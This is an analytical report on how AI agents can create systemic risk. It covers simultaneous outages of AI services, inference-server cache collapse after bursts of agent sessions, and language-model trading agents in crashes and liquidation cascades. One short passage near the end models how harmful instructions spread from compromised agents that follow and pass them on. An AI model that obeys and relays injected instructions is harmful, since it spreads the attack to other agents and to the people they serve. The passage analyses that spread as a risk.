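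The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI apologized to "impacted compute partners", and ITPro notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center. If Claude depended on the computers that failed, the two outages were a common shock. However, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI had not said what failed in Memphis and that Anthropic had not said whether its outage was related. The large cloud providers and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, reported no major problems that morning.

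According to ITPro, some users suggested that ChatGPT was overloaded because people and programs had switched to it when Claude and Grok failed. The timing fits, because OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. But OpenAI attributed the problem to a routing error, not excess demand. The best evidence would be the number of requests OpenAI received between 13:30 and 14:43 and the types of error it returned. Normal traffic until the routing error would rule out a cascade.

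Coincidence is also more plausible than it may seem. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over 90 days, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%, which is about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If every outage lasted one hour and the two companies' outages were independent, the chance of at least one overlap in 90 days would be about one in ten. A triple overlap would be much rarer, unless Claude and Grok failed for the same reason, in which case only two independent failures would have had to coincide that day.

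No one has yet established a common cause or a spillover from one company to another. But the outages that day exposed a weakness in the failover calculation, which assumes that only one provider fails at a time. An agent with Claude as its main model and Grok as its backup would have had no working model for almost three hours, however much spare capacity Grok normally has.

### How much of the trouble comes from agent traffic

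In its report for May, which covers nine incidents, GitHub (2026) wrote that its traffic was growing rapidly, "driven in large part by AI-assisted and agentic development workflows". By August, developers and their agents were making 2.9 billion commits (saved sets of code changes) per month, up from 1.4 billion in April. Neowin went further with the headline *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

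GitHub's claim is about growth, and the company does not blame agents for any particular outage. But growth in demand makes outages more likely, because it reduces spare capacity and moves a system from the stable state into the vulnerable one, where a routine update can be enough to start a failure. Any fast-growing group of users would have this effect, even if its members handled errors well.

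Some overloads start inside the provider. On 4 March 2026, an OpenAI scheduling system ran a large batch of waiting maintenance and other infrastructure tasks at once, and for about half an hour OpenAI had less capacity to run its models. OpenAI (2026) does not mention agent traffic as a cause, but agents that used its API had to deal with slow and failed calls. An internal fault like this can therefore trigger retries and switching to other providers.

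An incident at GitHub in April comes closer to agents interfering with one another. Users of its coding agent faced long delays starting new sessions, and jobs stayed in the queue. GitHub (2026) responded by caching more data to avoid unnecessary API calls, and began to separate the rate limits of different types of client. These remedies suggest that several types of client had been sharing one rate limit. If so, agents could have reached the limit even while the servers behind the API had spare capacity.

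## How a short burst can leave an AI service stuck

An inference server can get stuck in an overload even if no client retries. The three independent studies from November 2026 mentioned earlier showed this on servers that run agents. After ten minutes or less of extra sessions, a server stayed slow for the rest of the experiment, even though demand had returned to a level it had handled before. The cause is a feedback loop in the server's cache memory, which is the closest thing to a liquidity spiral that has been measured among AI agents.

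### What a cached session is worth

A language model computes a set of numbers for each token of its input and needs them again to process later text. The prefix cache keeps these numbers in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). If they are still there when the agent sends its next call (a hit), the server only has to process the new text. If they are gone (a miss), it has to process the whole text again before it can start its reply.

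A cache miss creates more work the longer the session has run. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (He, 2026) measured this for Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, on four GPUs. On a hit, each call added about 3,300 new tokens.

| Length of the session's text | Wait for the first token after a hit | Wait after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tokens | 0.18 seconds | 1.34 seconds |
| 78,000 tokens | 0.22 seconds | 2.85 seconds |
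| 130,000 tokens | 0.27 seconds | 5.32 seconds |
| 215,000 tokens | 0.35 seconds | 10.26 seconds |

Those extra seconds use GPU time that would otherwise go to other agents. Prices reflect this extra work. Zhu and colleagues note that providers charge about a tenth as much for cached input as for new input.

Agents depend on the cache more than chat users do because they send so much text so often. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, studied more than 121 million model calls in Microsoft's workplace software. The cache supplied about 80% of the input tokens for a research agent, but only 27% for a chat product.

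Cache memory is also scarce. Arya and colleagues estimate, from the design of a published model with 70 billion parameters, that each token takes up about 330 kilobytes. At that size, each of the longest 1% of research sessions would need more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100, a common data-center GPU. Most of this memory would sit idle, because the model works on a session for only 5.6% of the time the server would have to keep its text.

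Servers therefore reuse the memory that idle sessions occupy. vLLM and SGLang, the two server programs in the November experiments, evict the text that has gone unused for longest. This rule works well until slightly more sessions take turns than the memory can hold. Suppose the memory holds three sessions and four take turns in a fixed order. When the fourth arrives, the server evicts the first, which is the next to return. Making room for the first evicts the second, and so on, so no call finds its session's text in memory. The change was almost this abrupt in tests with sessions of 100,000 tokens. The server kept the full text of every session when there were 28, but of none when there were 32.

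Real sessions return at irregular times, so the hit rate (the share of input text that the cache supplies) falls gradually at first. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, it fell from 95% to 80% as the open sessions' combined text grew, then dropped sharply to about 30% when that text reached roughly twice the size of the cache.

### How slow calls make later calls slower

Anything that slows the server can start the loop. Calls take longer, so sessions stay open longer. New sessions keep arriving, so more are open at once and their combined text needs more memory. The server evicts the text of sessions that are waiting for a tool or for their turn. When those sessions return, the server has to recompute their text, which delays everyone's calls further.

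Little's law, a basic result about queues, connects the delay to the number of open sessions. In steady conditions, the average number of sessions in a system equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one stays. If sessions arrive at rate λ and each makes T calls, with an average of Z seconds of tool time and R seconds of waiting for the reply per call, the number of open sessions is

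N = λ × T × (Z + R).

In Huang and Liu's main experiment, 0.035 sessions arrived per second, each session made 25 calls, and tools took 5 seconds on average. About ten sessions were open while the server was healthy, so the formula gives a reply time of about 6 seconds. The cache had room for about 18 sessions of average length, and the formula gives 18 open sessions when replies take about 16 seconds. If a slowdown keeps replies above 16 seconds for long enough, the open sessions therefore outgrow the cache. These figures are rough because Little's law does not hold exactly while a backlog is growing.

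Huang and Liu tracked this process in one of their runs. Before the burst, the open sessions' text would have filled about 60% of the cache. The burst raised that to 140%, and the input the server had to process rose from about 1,100 tokens per second to 6,400. By the end of the run, the open sessions had 4.8 times as much text as the cache could hold. In the matching run without a burst, their text never exceeded 83% of the cache's capacity.

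The agents in this loop do nothing unusual. An agent that waits longer sends fewer calls per minute, but its session also competes for memory for longer, so waiting can still harm others.

Earlier work had found parts of the loop. *ThunderAgent* (2026) reports that repeated eviction made requests take up to 7.14 times as long when a large open model, GLM 4.6, served many agents on sixteen GPUs. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the cache hit rate dropped from about 98% to between 16% and 26%, and the server generated output up to 66% more slowly.

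In *KAIROS*, Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati (2026) set off the same process by trying to save electricity. Lowering a GPU's clock speed from 1,680 to 900 megahertz cut its power use by about 30% with little slowdown. At still lower settings, sessions piled up until their text no longer fit in memory, and energy use rose again. The clock speed stayed low throughout the slowdown, so the experiment could not show what happens once the cause of a slowdown is removed.

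### The same traffic with and without a burst

Lu and colleagues replayed 216 recorded sessions of agents working on computer tasks, using one GPU to process input and another to write output. Sessions arrived at an average of 3.3 per minute throughout the run, and in some runs the researchers added more sessions for ten minutes.

After a surge of 33%, the server recovered within twenty minutes. After a surge of 100%, which added only about 33 sessions, it kept getting worse even after the surge ended. The hit rate fell from 95% to 27%, and the median wait for the first token of a reply rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute. Of the sessions that arrived in the following hour, the server usefully completed 17, compared with 138 in the run without a surge.

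The drop from 138 to 17 depends partly on what counts as useful. A session counted only if it took no more than four times as long as it would on an idle server and the server wrote its text at a steady pace. After the surge, the server still completed 80% as many calls as it did without one. Many sessions were making progress, but too slowly to count.

Huang and Liu compared twelve pairs of runs on a single GPU with an eight-billion-parameter model. Both runs in each pair received the same sessions at the same times for 90 minutes, and one also received a burst of about 16 extra sessions over five minutes. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst became degraded and stayed that way. Both runs degraded in two pairs, and neither did in one. If bursts made no difference, the degraded runs in those nine pairs would be either all with the burst or all without it only about once in 256 times.

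The two collapses without a burst came 25 and 30 minutes into their runs. At this load, ordinary fluctuations in arrivals were sometimes enough to trigger a collapse, so the burst made a collapse much more likely but was not necessary. The results for a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, are weaker evidence that a past burst decides the outcome. One of its four runs with a burst stayed degraded, but a longer run without a burst also collapsed after about 55 minutes.

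Valse and Jannesari tested five combinations of server program, GPU, model and memory size, each at two loads, with three runs per load. In all 30 runs, a burst of 200 sessions within a minute left the server without a single hit until the run ended about two hours later. All 30 matching runs without a burst stayed healthy. Under criteria set before the runs, a server counted as trapped only if its backlog also grew at a minimum speed. Only 23 of the 30 met that requirement, because the backlogs of the other seven grew more slowly.

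A burst of 200 sessions in a minute is extreme, about 30 times the normal arrival rate on the paper's main test server, so Valse and Jannesari also tried smaller ones. Bursts of 25 and 40 sessions never left the server stuck, a burst of 50 did in one of three runs, and bursts of 60 and 100 always did. The threshold will be different on other servers. Even on the same server, burst size alone does not determine the outcome. Huang and Liu saw bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions cause a collapse while one of 17 did not, probably because the outcome also depends on how many sessions are already open and how long their texts are.

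Ordinary traffic peaks are a danger mainly to servers running close to their limit. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, a server at half its maximum steady load got stuck only after a surge of 300%. Near the maximum, surges of 25% to 50% were enough. In two records of real traffic from Alibaba, scaled down to a single deployment, the busiest ten minutes had 16% to 49% more arrivals than the hourly average.

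### What keeps the server stuck

A short burst of sessions can leave a server with a growing backlog even after the burst sessions have finished. To test this, Lu and colleagues sent short sessions at four times the normal rate for ten minutes in each of two runs. At the end of the burst, each run had about 110 open sessions, 65 of them from the burst. In one run, the researchers terminated those 65, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In the other, they let the sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes. By then ordinary sessions had accumulated too, and their number kept growing after the last burst session had finished. At the end of that run, 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions were open as in a run without a burst.

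This is the most direct evidence for the loop, because the two runs differed only in the leftover sessions. It comes from a single pair of runs, but Huang and Liu found the same persistence in seven of their eleven degraded runs with a burst. In those seven, the hit rate stayed between 10% and 12% even after all the burst sessions had finished, no higher than the share of text that all sessions had in common.

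Huang and Liu's runs without a cache, described earlier, show how an ordinary backlog behaves after a burst. The burst raised the backlog to between 17 and 43 sessions. The backlog then shrank, though two of the four servers had not quite caught up by the end. An ordinary backlog can therefore last a long time, but it does not keep growing at a load the server can carry.

Valse and Jannesari counted about 100 hours of stuck operation over 50 runs in which the server handled calls in order of arrival, and no server recovered by itself. When the researchers instead had SGLang prioritize calls with the most cached text, four of nine trapped runs escaped. SGLang drops this ordering while more than 128 calls are waiting.

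The main counterexample is a simulation by He of robots controlled by language models. The robots shared one server, and each started a new task as soon as it finished the last. Increasing the number of robots from 20 to 32 cut the server's completed calls from 2.4 per second to 0.6, so overloading the cache was just as damaging here. But when He removed the overload, the cache hit rate recovered in both test runs, in one of them within about six minutes.

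The likely reason is that a fixed group of robots can never have more open sessions than robots. When the server slows down, the robots also start new tasks less often. In the other three experiments, new sessions arrived at the same average rate however slow the server was. So the trap probably requires demand that does not fall when service gets worse. Scheduled jobs fit this description, while developers who start agents by hand may stop after a few slow replies.

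Events other than a burst of demand can also leave a server stuck. Valse and Jannesari sent no extra sessions but made every tool call take 30 seconds longer, which keeps sessions open longer. When this slowdown lasted 15 minutes, it trapped one of three servers, and when it lasted 30 minutes, it trapped all three. An outage at a search provider could therefore leave an inference server stuck after the provider has recovered, even if no agent retries its searches. In Huang and Liu's tests, emptying the cache, as a restart does, trapped one of five servers. Switching from short sessions to long ones trapped both servers on which they tried it.

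### The two capacities in numbers

Under the two-capacity condition, a degraded state can last if demand lies between the stressed and the healthy capacity. Huang and Liu's figures can be used to check this. With a working cache, the server completed up to 1.27 calls per second, or about 0.05 sessions per second at 25 calls per session.

Huang and Liu based the stressed capacity on the server's processing time when nothing is in the cache, which they measured at about 0.146 milliseconds per input token. A session has 25 calls that average 21,600 tokens each, so a session in which every call misses the cache takes about 78 seconds of server time. At that rate, the server can complete 1/78, or about 0.013, sessions per second.

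| | Sessions per second | Sessions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity when the cache works | 0.05 | 180 |
| Demand | 0.035 | 126 |
| Capacity when every call misses | 0.013 | 47 |

Demand is 70% of the upper capacity but 2.7 times the lower one, so the backlog should grow by about 80 sessions per hour once the cache has failed. Starting from the usual ten open sessions plus the 16 from the burst, it would reach about 115 by the end of the run. In the nine pairs where only the burst run degraded, that run ended with between 109 and 159 open sessions, so the estimate is roughly right but somewhat low.

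Huang and Liu also tested the lower capacity directly by reducing demand after a collapse. The backlog still grew at 0.014 sessions per second, stayed about level at 0.010, and shrank at 0.006. The break-even point is therefore close to the calculated 0.013. An operator would have to turn away more than 60% of normal demand just to stop the backlog from growing. In the one run at 0.006, the cache still had not recovered when the observation ended.

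### Why the usual gauges mislead

Before the surge, Lu and colleagues' server used only a twelfth of its capacity for processing input, about 2,500 of 31,000 tokens per second, because the cache was supplying 95% of the text. The agents were sending about 50,000 tokens per second, more than the server could have processed without the cache. Utilization counts only the input the cache doesn't supply, so it can be low on a server that would fail without its cache.

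Memory gauges have a similar gap. He points out that vLLM's standard gauge counts the memory used by running calls but not by text kept for idle sessions. In one test, an automatic controller was supposed to admit fewer sessions when this gauge was high and the cache hit rate was low. It made 80 decisions and never lowered the limit, although the cache was already failing.

Load tests can also end too early to catch a collapse. In six half-hour runs with 24 robots, the hit rate held up in two and collapsed in the other four after 8 to 20 minutes, so a five-minute test would have missed every collapse.

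A stuck server has busy processors and slow replies, as it would under ordinary overload. Operators can tell the two apart by the low cache hit rate, but only after the damage has begun. They can get earlier warning by comparing the total text in open sessions with the size of the cache, which shows how much room is left while the hit rate is still high.

Lu and colleagues write that a stuck server's throughput "sets the scale" of the cut in demand needed for recovery. That is a reasonable rough guide, but Valse and Jannesari show that it can be wrong by enough to matter.

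A stuck server works mostly on young sessions, as described earlier, so in the researchers' main workload it completed 1.1 to 2 times as many sessions as it could have with the normal mix of sessions and no cache. In three runs, the researchers cut arrivals below this throughput but kept them above the capacity without a cache. All three servers were still stuck at the end. In three other runs, they cut arrivals to about 85% of the capacity without a cache. The backlogs shrank, but the servers were still stuck an hour and three quarters later, and the model predicts that clearing the backlogs would have taken about seven hours.

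The error can also go the other way. When almost every session made exactly 20 calls, the sessions from the burst moved through the queue together. The server completed almost nothing for about 40 minutes, then many sessions finished at once, and after that it completed only about half of what it could have without a cache. An operator relying on that figure would turn away more agents than necessary. Huang and Liu's sessions all had exactly 25 calls, so the same effect may explain why most of their backlogs exceeded the simple estimate.

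The server's capacity without a cache is a safer guide, and operators can measure it in advance by switching the cache off on a test server. They can also use this figure to check whether normal demand is already high enough for a burst to leave the server stuck.

### From test servers to commercial services

The November experiments had consistent results despite using different server programs, GPUs and workloads, so the trap is well established on small systems. How often it occurs in commercial services is unknown. None of the three papers traces a public outage to this loop, and Huang and Liu state they have no evidence from production.

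The test systems had one to four GPUs and ran models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The sessions were either recordings or random text of a realistic length. In the tests by Huang and Liu and by Valse and Jannesari, clients never retried or gave up. Real users who give up would help the server recover, while retries would make recovery harder.

A large provider can spread a burst over many servers and keep evicted text in cheaper memory, but extra memory helps only up to a point. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, the system could recover from a 100% surge at loads of up to 9 sessions per minute, and adding 40 times as much memory raised that limit to 19.5. When Huang and Liu added ordinary computer memory with room for about twice as many tokens as the GPU cache, four of six servers still got stuck after a burst, though later than they had without it.

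Moving sessions away from a stuck server spreads the load, but it can cause many cache misses on the servers that receive them, whose caches may also be close to their limit. In Microsoft's records, the cache supplied about 89% of a call's text when the same group of servers had handled the session's previous call to that model, but only 29% when the call went to a different group in the same region.

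A provider could recognize this stuck state from its own records. The cache hit rate would stay low after arrivals returned to normal, the number of open sessions would keep rising, and service would recover soon after someone ended or paused some sessions. Public incident reports rarely include these figures.

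## AI traders, leverage and forced selling

An AI agent that trades with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, as a hedge fund may. If thousands of such agents traded under the same margin and loss limits, they might produce the same kind of liquidity spiral as hedge funds, but faster. Trading by language models is new, but ordinary programs have long traded by fixed rules, and two crashes show how such rules can interact.

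### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the E-mini, a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500, fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) analyzes the trading records of individual accounts and quotes at length from the official report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

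According to the official report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon resold many of them.

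That trading raised the volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose. If each contract it sold led to h trades in all, as intermediaries passed the contract on, the loop gain would be 0.09 × h, and the selling would feed on itself if h exceeded about 11. The actual value of h is uncertain, but volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes while the price was falling. At the earlier volume, the 9% rule would have spread those sales over roughly an hour and three quarters.

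The rule makes sense if heavy trading means many buyers are willing to hold the contracts, but buyers were disappearing. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. A five-second trading pause then ended the fall. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that investigators identified a firm that sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51. If this was the same seller, it kept selling for more than five minutes after the price began to recover, so its sales alone cannot explain the fall, and the return of buyers must have mattered too.

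Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders often beat slower traders to the last few contracts at the best price just before it moved. This may have raised the cost of staying in the market for traditional market makers, but the researchers could not measure that cost because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data. Regulators based the official report's account of the trigger partly on an early version of the paper, so the two sources are not independent.

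Individual stocks kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and there were few buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. This part of the crash was closer to a liquidity spiral because loss limits triggered sales, though the sellers may not have borrowed anything.

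### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Borrowing was central to the crash in cryptocurrency markets on 10 October 2025. Many traders there use perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let them bet on a coin's price with a deposit much smaller than the position. Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026), in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, explain what happens when the bet goes wrong:

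1. When the trader's equity approaches zero, the exchange's software closes some or all of the position by trading in the market. This is called liquidation.
2. If the trade brings in too little to cover the trader's loss, an insurance fund pays the difference where it can.
3. If a deficit remains, the exchange closes positions of traders who are winning and uses some of their profits to cover it. This last resort is called auto-deleveraging.

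In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a price fall of about 10% wipes out a trader's whole stake. During the 1987 crash, the Federal Reserve could encourage banks to keep lending. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2025) argues that automatic liquidation can speed up a crash because there is no lender to persuade.

News about tariffs triggered the liquidations on 10 October. On Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade, Chitra and colleagues count $2.10 billion of liquidations between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. The exchange also carried out about 16 rounds of auto-deleveraging, a procedure designed to run once.

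Estimates of the winning traders' unnecessary losses differ widely. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that the exchange took $704.6 million from them to cover a deficit of $304.5 million, an excess of about $400 million. Chitra and colleagues put the excess at $45.0 million to $51.7 million. The $2.047 billion figure in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) is the size of the positions that auto-deleveraging closed, not the money their owners lost.

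The size of the crash across all exchanges is harder to establish because Binance, another large exchange, no longer provides detailed records of its liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) had to infer forced sales within the day from indirect signs, such as the number of contracts still open.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) measures the loop gain using Hyperliquid's records, which are complete enough to allow it. As in the earlier single-fund example, the gain depends on how far each sale lowers the price and how much more selling that fall forces. It stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 throughout the crash, which would turn an initial 10% fall into one of 11% to 12.5%. After the steepest hour of the fall, 88% of the remaining forced selling took place within thirty minutes.

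On this evidence, the crash on Hyperliquid was mostly a large shock that hit many heavily leveraged positions at once, not a runaway spiral. But the exchange's safety mechanisms kept 63% of the forced selling off the open market. If the measured gain counts only the sales that reached the market, the gain without those mechanisms would have been roughly 0.3 to 0.5. It could have been even higher, because each additional sale would have met fewer buyers. The measurement also leaves out other exchanges, where forced sales on Hyperliquid can lower prices and cause liquidations.

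Auto-deleveraging weakens the loop by matching winners with losers directly, so that no sale reaches the market. But the exchange may close a winning bet that a trader was using to hedge another position. A trader who owns coins and has bet on a price fall as protection, for example, may sell the coins once that protection is gone.

| Episode | Hard rule | Local adjustment | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
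| E-mini futures, 2010 | Sell 9% of recent volume at any price | Sell faster as volume rises | Traders resell the contracts, which raises volume |
| Individual stocks, 2010 | Sell once the price falls to a set level | Automatic sale | The sale lowers the price and can trigger other stop-losses |
| Hyperliquid, 2025 | Keep enough margin | The exchange closes the position | The sale lowers the price and uses up other traders' margin |

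Measuring the gain in advance may not give much warning. Garcia Seuma also estimated the gain before seven crypto crashes from 2022 to 2025. The estimates did not reliably show which declines would lead to cascades, and they did not predict how much the initial selling would grow.

### Language models in a simulated crash

No published simulation seems to combine language-model traders with borrowed money and margin calls. The closest is in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), where the agents own their shares outright but can have loss limits.

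Three models first decided what to do with 300 shares in 108 market situations, three times per situation. When there was no news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the position was already losing money. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and the position was 3% below its purchase price. It behaved much as if it had a loss limit, although nothing forced it to sell.

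Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a stock worth $100, with up to 800 agents that followed these measured habits. Each agent made a decision every 240 seconds and sold its whole position in one order. Other traders bought 80 shares per second for each dollar the price was below $100. In the most severe test, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 per second. The price had to fall by about $9.20 before the other traders bought shares at that rate.

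| Agents in the market | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| 400 with Luna | 9.2% |
| 400 with Gemini | 10.8% |
| 400 with DeepSeek | 17.3% |
| 800 with DeepSeek | 23.7% |
| 400 with DeepSeek, deciding every 60 seconds | 35.9% |

The last row suggests that speed can make a crash deeper as well as quicker. If 400 agents sell all their shares over 240 seconds, they add 500 shares per second to the market. If they sell over 60 seconds instead, they add 2,000 per second, but the buyers are no faster than before.

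Adding a stop-loss made the results much worse. When each agent automatically sold its shares at a loss of 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The 400 agents together held 120,000 shares. Selling them all at once would lower the price by $48 even at the simulation's lowest price impact, and that impact could rise fivefold as the market became more volatile.

The other 50 runs are probably those in which Luna's agents faced the smaller outside seller, because with that seller the price fell only 2.6% on average and usually didn't trigger the limit. A 3% limit that stopped agents from trading but let them keep their shares kept the severe crash at 9.2%. A loss limit can therefore prevent or cause a spiral, depending on whether it stops the agent from trading or makes it sell.

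The exact figures are uncertain, partly because each model gave only nine answers in each type of situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. A more important limitation is that the agents had no debts and no lender could raise their margins. The simulation therefore tests common loss limits but not the margin spiral, which could make a crash worse.

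### Why it matters whether prices return to value

In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (July 2026), Novotny simulated markets with simple rule-based traders instead of language models and found that a leverage spiral had almost no effect. Some traders had borrowed money and had to sell when their margin ran out. Others kept offering to buy and sell near the asset's fundamental value, however far the price had moved. This anchors the price, because anyone who has to sell soon finds buyers near that value again.

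Novotny linked a stressed market to a calm one that contained the leveraged traders, and measured stress as the share of time when a market had no buyers or no sellers. The measured effect of the forced-selling spiral on stress in the calm market was an increase of only 0.0004, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But none of the leveraged traders ran out of margin, so the spiral never started. Trouble in the first market was too weak to trigger it, so the result doesn't show that forced selling is harmless.

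Direct shocks are a better test of the anchor. A burst of sell orders raised the stress measure to between 0.70 and 0.88, but it fell back to about 0.04 once the burst ended, and the price returned to its fundamental value. Novotny then gradually weakened the anchor by having traders base their offers on a mixture of fundamental value and current price:

reference price = a × fundamental value + (1 − a) × current price.

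The anchor has full strength when a is one, and buyers follow the price down when a is zero. Without the anchor, the leverage spiral sustained itself and stress reached 0.303, compared with 0.102 when the same amount of selling came from outside the loop.

Wang and Saxena's simulation also has traders who anchor the price by buying below $100. Halving their number deepened the severe crash from 9.2% to 18.4% without agents and from 17.3% to 31.6% with 400 DeepSeek agents. Doubling the original number reduced the falls to 4.6% and 8.6%, respectively.

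In both simulations, these buyers know the fundamental value and never run out of money. Real buyers may run short of capital, as speculators do in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. They may also be unable to tell a shortage of buyers from bad news, or may all read the same false information, as Ross and colleagues' agents did. Many crypto coins have no earnings from which to estimate a value. An AI agent that judges an asset's worth mainly from its recent price would act like Novotny's traders when *a* is zero.

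A price that falls below its fundamental value can recover too slowly to protect borrowers. The E-mini recovered within half an hour in 2010, and many of the stocks that quantitative funds held in August 2007 recovered within days, but anyone who had to sell near the bottom still lost money. An exchange that closes leveraged positions within minutes can therefore turn a temporary price fall into permanent losses.

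### Limits in published trading agents

Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and examined the code, which is public for seven of them. In all seven, the language model may receive advice about risk, but no separate program enforces a stop-loss, a maximum position or a maximum loss. One release lacks the risk agent and stop-loss described in its paper.

These are research prototypes, and none of the released code can place a real order. Anyone who connects one to a brokerage account becomes subject to the broker's rules. In the United States, brokers with direct access to a market must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Lenders and exchanges enforce margin requirements whatever the agent's code contains. Agents that lack their own limits would therefore still trade under hard constraints, but they have no dependable way to reduce risk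 before someone else closes their positions.

They are also slow. One of the designs, TradingAgents, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration, so it could have made about three decisions during the liquidations on Hyperliquid. In a spiral involving agents like this, the exchange's ordinary liquidation software would do the fast selling, and the agents would contribute mainly by holding similar leveraged positions beforehand.

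The review also considers how harmful instructions could spread from one compromised agent to others. Suppose k agents read each message, and each has a probability p of following the instructions and passing them on. The average number of new cases from each compromised agent is

R = k × p.

A lasting outbreak is possible only if R is above one. If ten agents read each message and each has a 15% chance of passing the instructions on, R is 1.5. Even then, an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out by chance about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that agents respond independently and that messages rarely reach the same agent twice, so it applies only early in an outbreak.

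R plays the same role as the loop gain, but a price cascade doesn't need a compromised agent. Every trader can see a falling price, and each may have a good reason to sell. Removing compromised agents would therefore stop the spread of harmful instructions but not a price cascade, which buyers can stop by stepping in.

### Official warnings and the amount of AI trading

Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also cite the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which warned that institutions may act alike if they use the same models and data. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents.

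The best-supported claim is that models make similar decisions. The evidence includes trading experiments by Ross and colleagues and a prediction-market study, cited by Wang and Saxena, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Simulations and the losses of quantitative funds in 2007 also support the claim that similar positions can deepen a market fall. We can still only infer whether AI agents already hold enough of the same assets, with enough borrowed money, to cause a meltdown.

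Robinhood, an American brokerage, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, which is the main figure for actual use. That count does not cover how much the accounts trade, how much they borrow or how many use the same model. If every account held $30,000 of shares, as in the simulation, they would hold about $4.5 billion in total, slightly more than the 2010 seller set out to sell. But they would probably own many different stocks and would not all sell within a few minutes unless a common model, news item or loss limit led them to.

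## What trading halts do and fail to do

When sales keep pushing a price down, an exchange can pause trading under a circuit breaker, a rule that stops or limits activity when a measured signal crosses a threshold and determines when activity may resume. American stock exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A halt prevents forced sales while it lasts, but anyone who had to sell before it usually still has to sell afterwards. The halt can end a spiral only if something changes in the meantime, such as the number of buyers.

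### Three kinds of halt

| | Market-wide halt | Price band on one security | Short pause on one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | S&P 500 compared with its previous close | Price compared with its average over five minutes | Price that waiting stop-loss orders would cause |
| Threshold | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | 5% either way for large companies, 10% for most others | Six index points (E-mini, 2010) |
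| Action | 15-minute halt at 7% and 13%, closure for the day at 20% | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds | Five-second pause |
| Reopening | Auction for each security, or the next trading day after a 20% fall | Auction, which the exchange can postpone | Auction |

The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes the market-wide rules. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. In a reopening auction, an exchange collects orders without executing them, then sets a single price at which they trade. If that price would fall outside a set range, some exchanges widen the range and try again five minutes later.

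The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) scheme sets price bands. In an example on the LULD Plan's website, a large company's share has a reference price of $25, so nobody may trade it below $23.75. If sellers offer it at $23.75 and find no buyers, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues if buyers take all those offers or the sellers withdraw them before it ends. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading.

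Stop-loss orders can set one another off. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, has software that checks for this before executing the orders. In 2010, the exchange paused trading for five seconds if the orders would have moved the E-mini by more than six points, or about half a percent. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause.

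### Why a halt may help or backfire

A halt gives the late buyers in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model time to arrive. It also gives information time to spread, as Greenwald and Stein argued in 1991. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe runs in securities markets that are similar to bank runs, in which people rush to withdraw because they expect others to. They call circuit breakers the standard tool against such runs, but an "ill-understood and understudied" one.

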